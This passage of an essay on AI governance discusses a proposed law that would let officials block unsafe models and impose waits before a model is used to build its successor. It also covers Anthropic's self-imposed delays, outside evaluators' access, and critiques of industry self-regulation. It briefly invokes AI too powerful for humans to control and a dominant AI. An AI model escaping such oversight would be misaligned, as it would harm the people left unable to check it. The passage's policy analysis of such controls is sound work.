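Two months later Amodei published his second essay, which outlines a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent tests would let the government block an unsafe model. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

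A fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. If a company needs four months to build each new generation, a wait of 60 days makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts those four months to one, the same wait triples the cycle. Even if building took no time, there could be only about six generations a year. This would limit the runaway growth that the event requires, provided every leading company obeyed the rule and none found a way round it.

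Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Under the race model, we would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days, since a company that waits falls behind unless its rivals wait too.

### Who can say no?

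These measures let more people see what happens inside the companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October Anthropic has given six METR researchers access to its new models, similar to the access its own employees have. If they find that the company is breaking its promises, they can report it. That makes Critch's approach more realistic, because it gives evidence to people outside the company. It also differs from the openness that worried Armstrong and colleagues, as long as the evaluators reveal how careful a company is but not how far ahead it is.

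People who see a danger may not be able to stop it. Under the voluntary measures, Anthropic decided how long to wait and when to resume training, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it. The accord similarly relies on company boards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI continued to release their most advanced models after September, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Anthropic released two in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. It had warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, so its new shareholders have a financial reason to want it to move quickly.

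Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could produce a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection stands even if Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive who is right about the danger may still set the pace to suit his own company without noticing.

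Amodei's proposed law would go further than anything the companies have done so far, because officials could block a model that its makers wanted to use. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further still and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. A lawsuit also asks a court to stop five companies from developing such AI. A law is more likely now that Democrats are about to control Congress, according to Punto Informatico, but Trump could veto it. Even if a law passed, American officials would make the decision, and most of the people who would have to live with a dominant AI do not vote in American elections.
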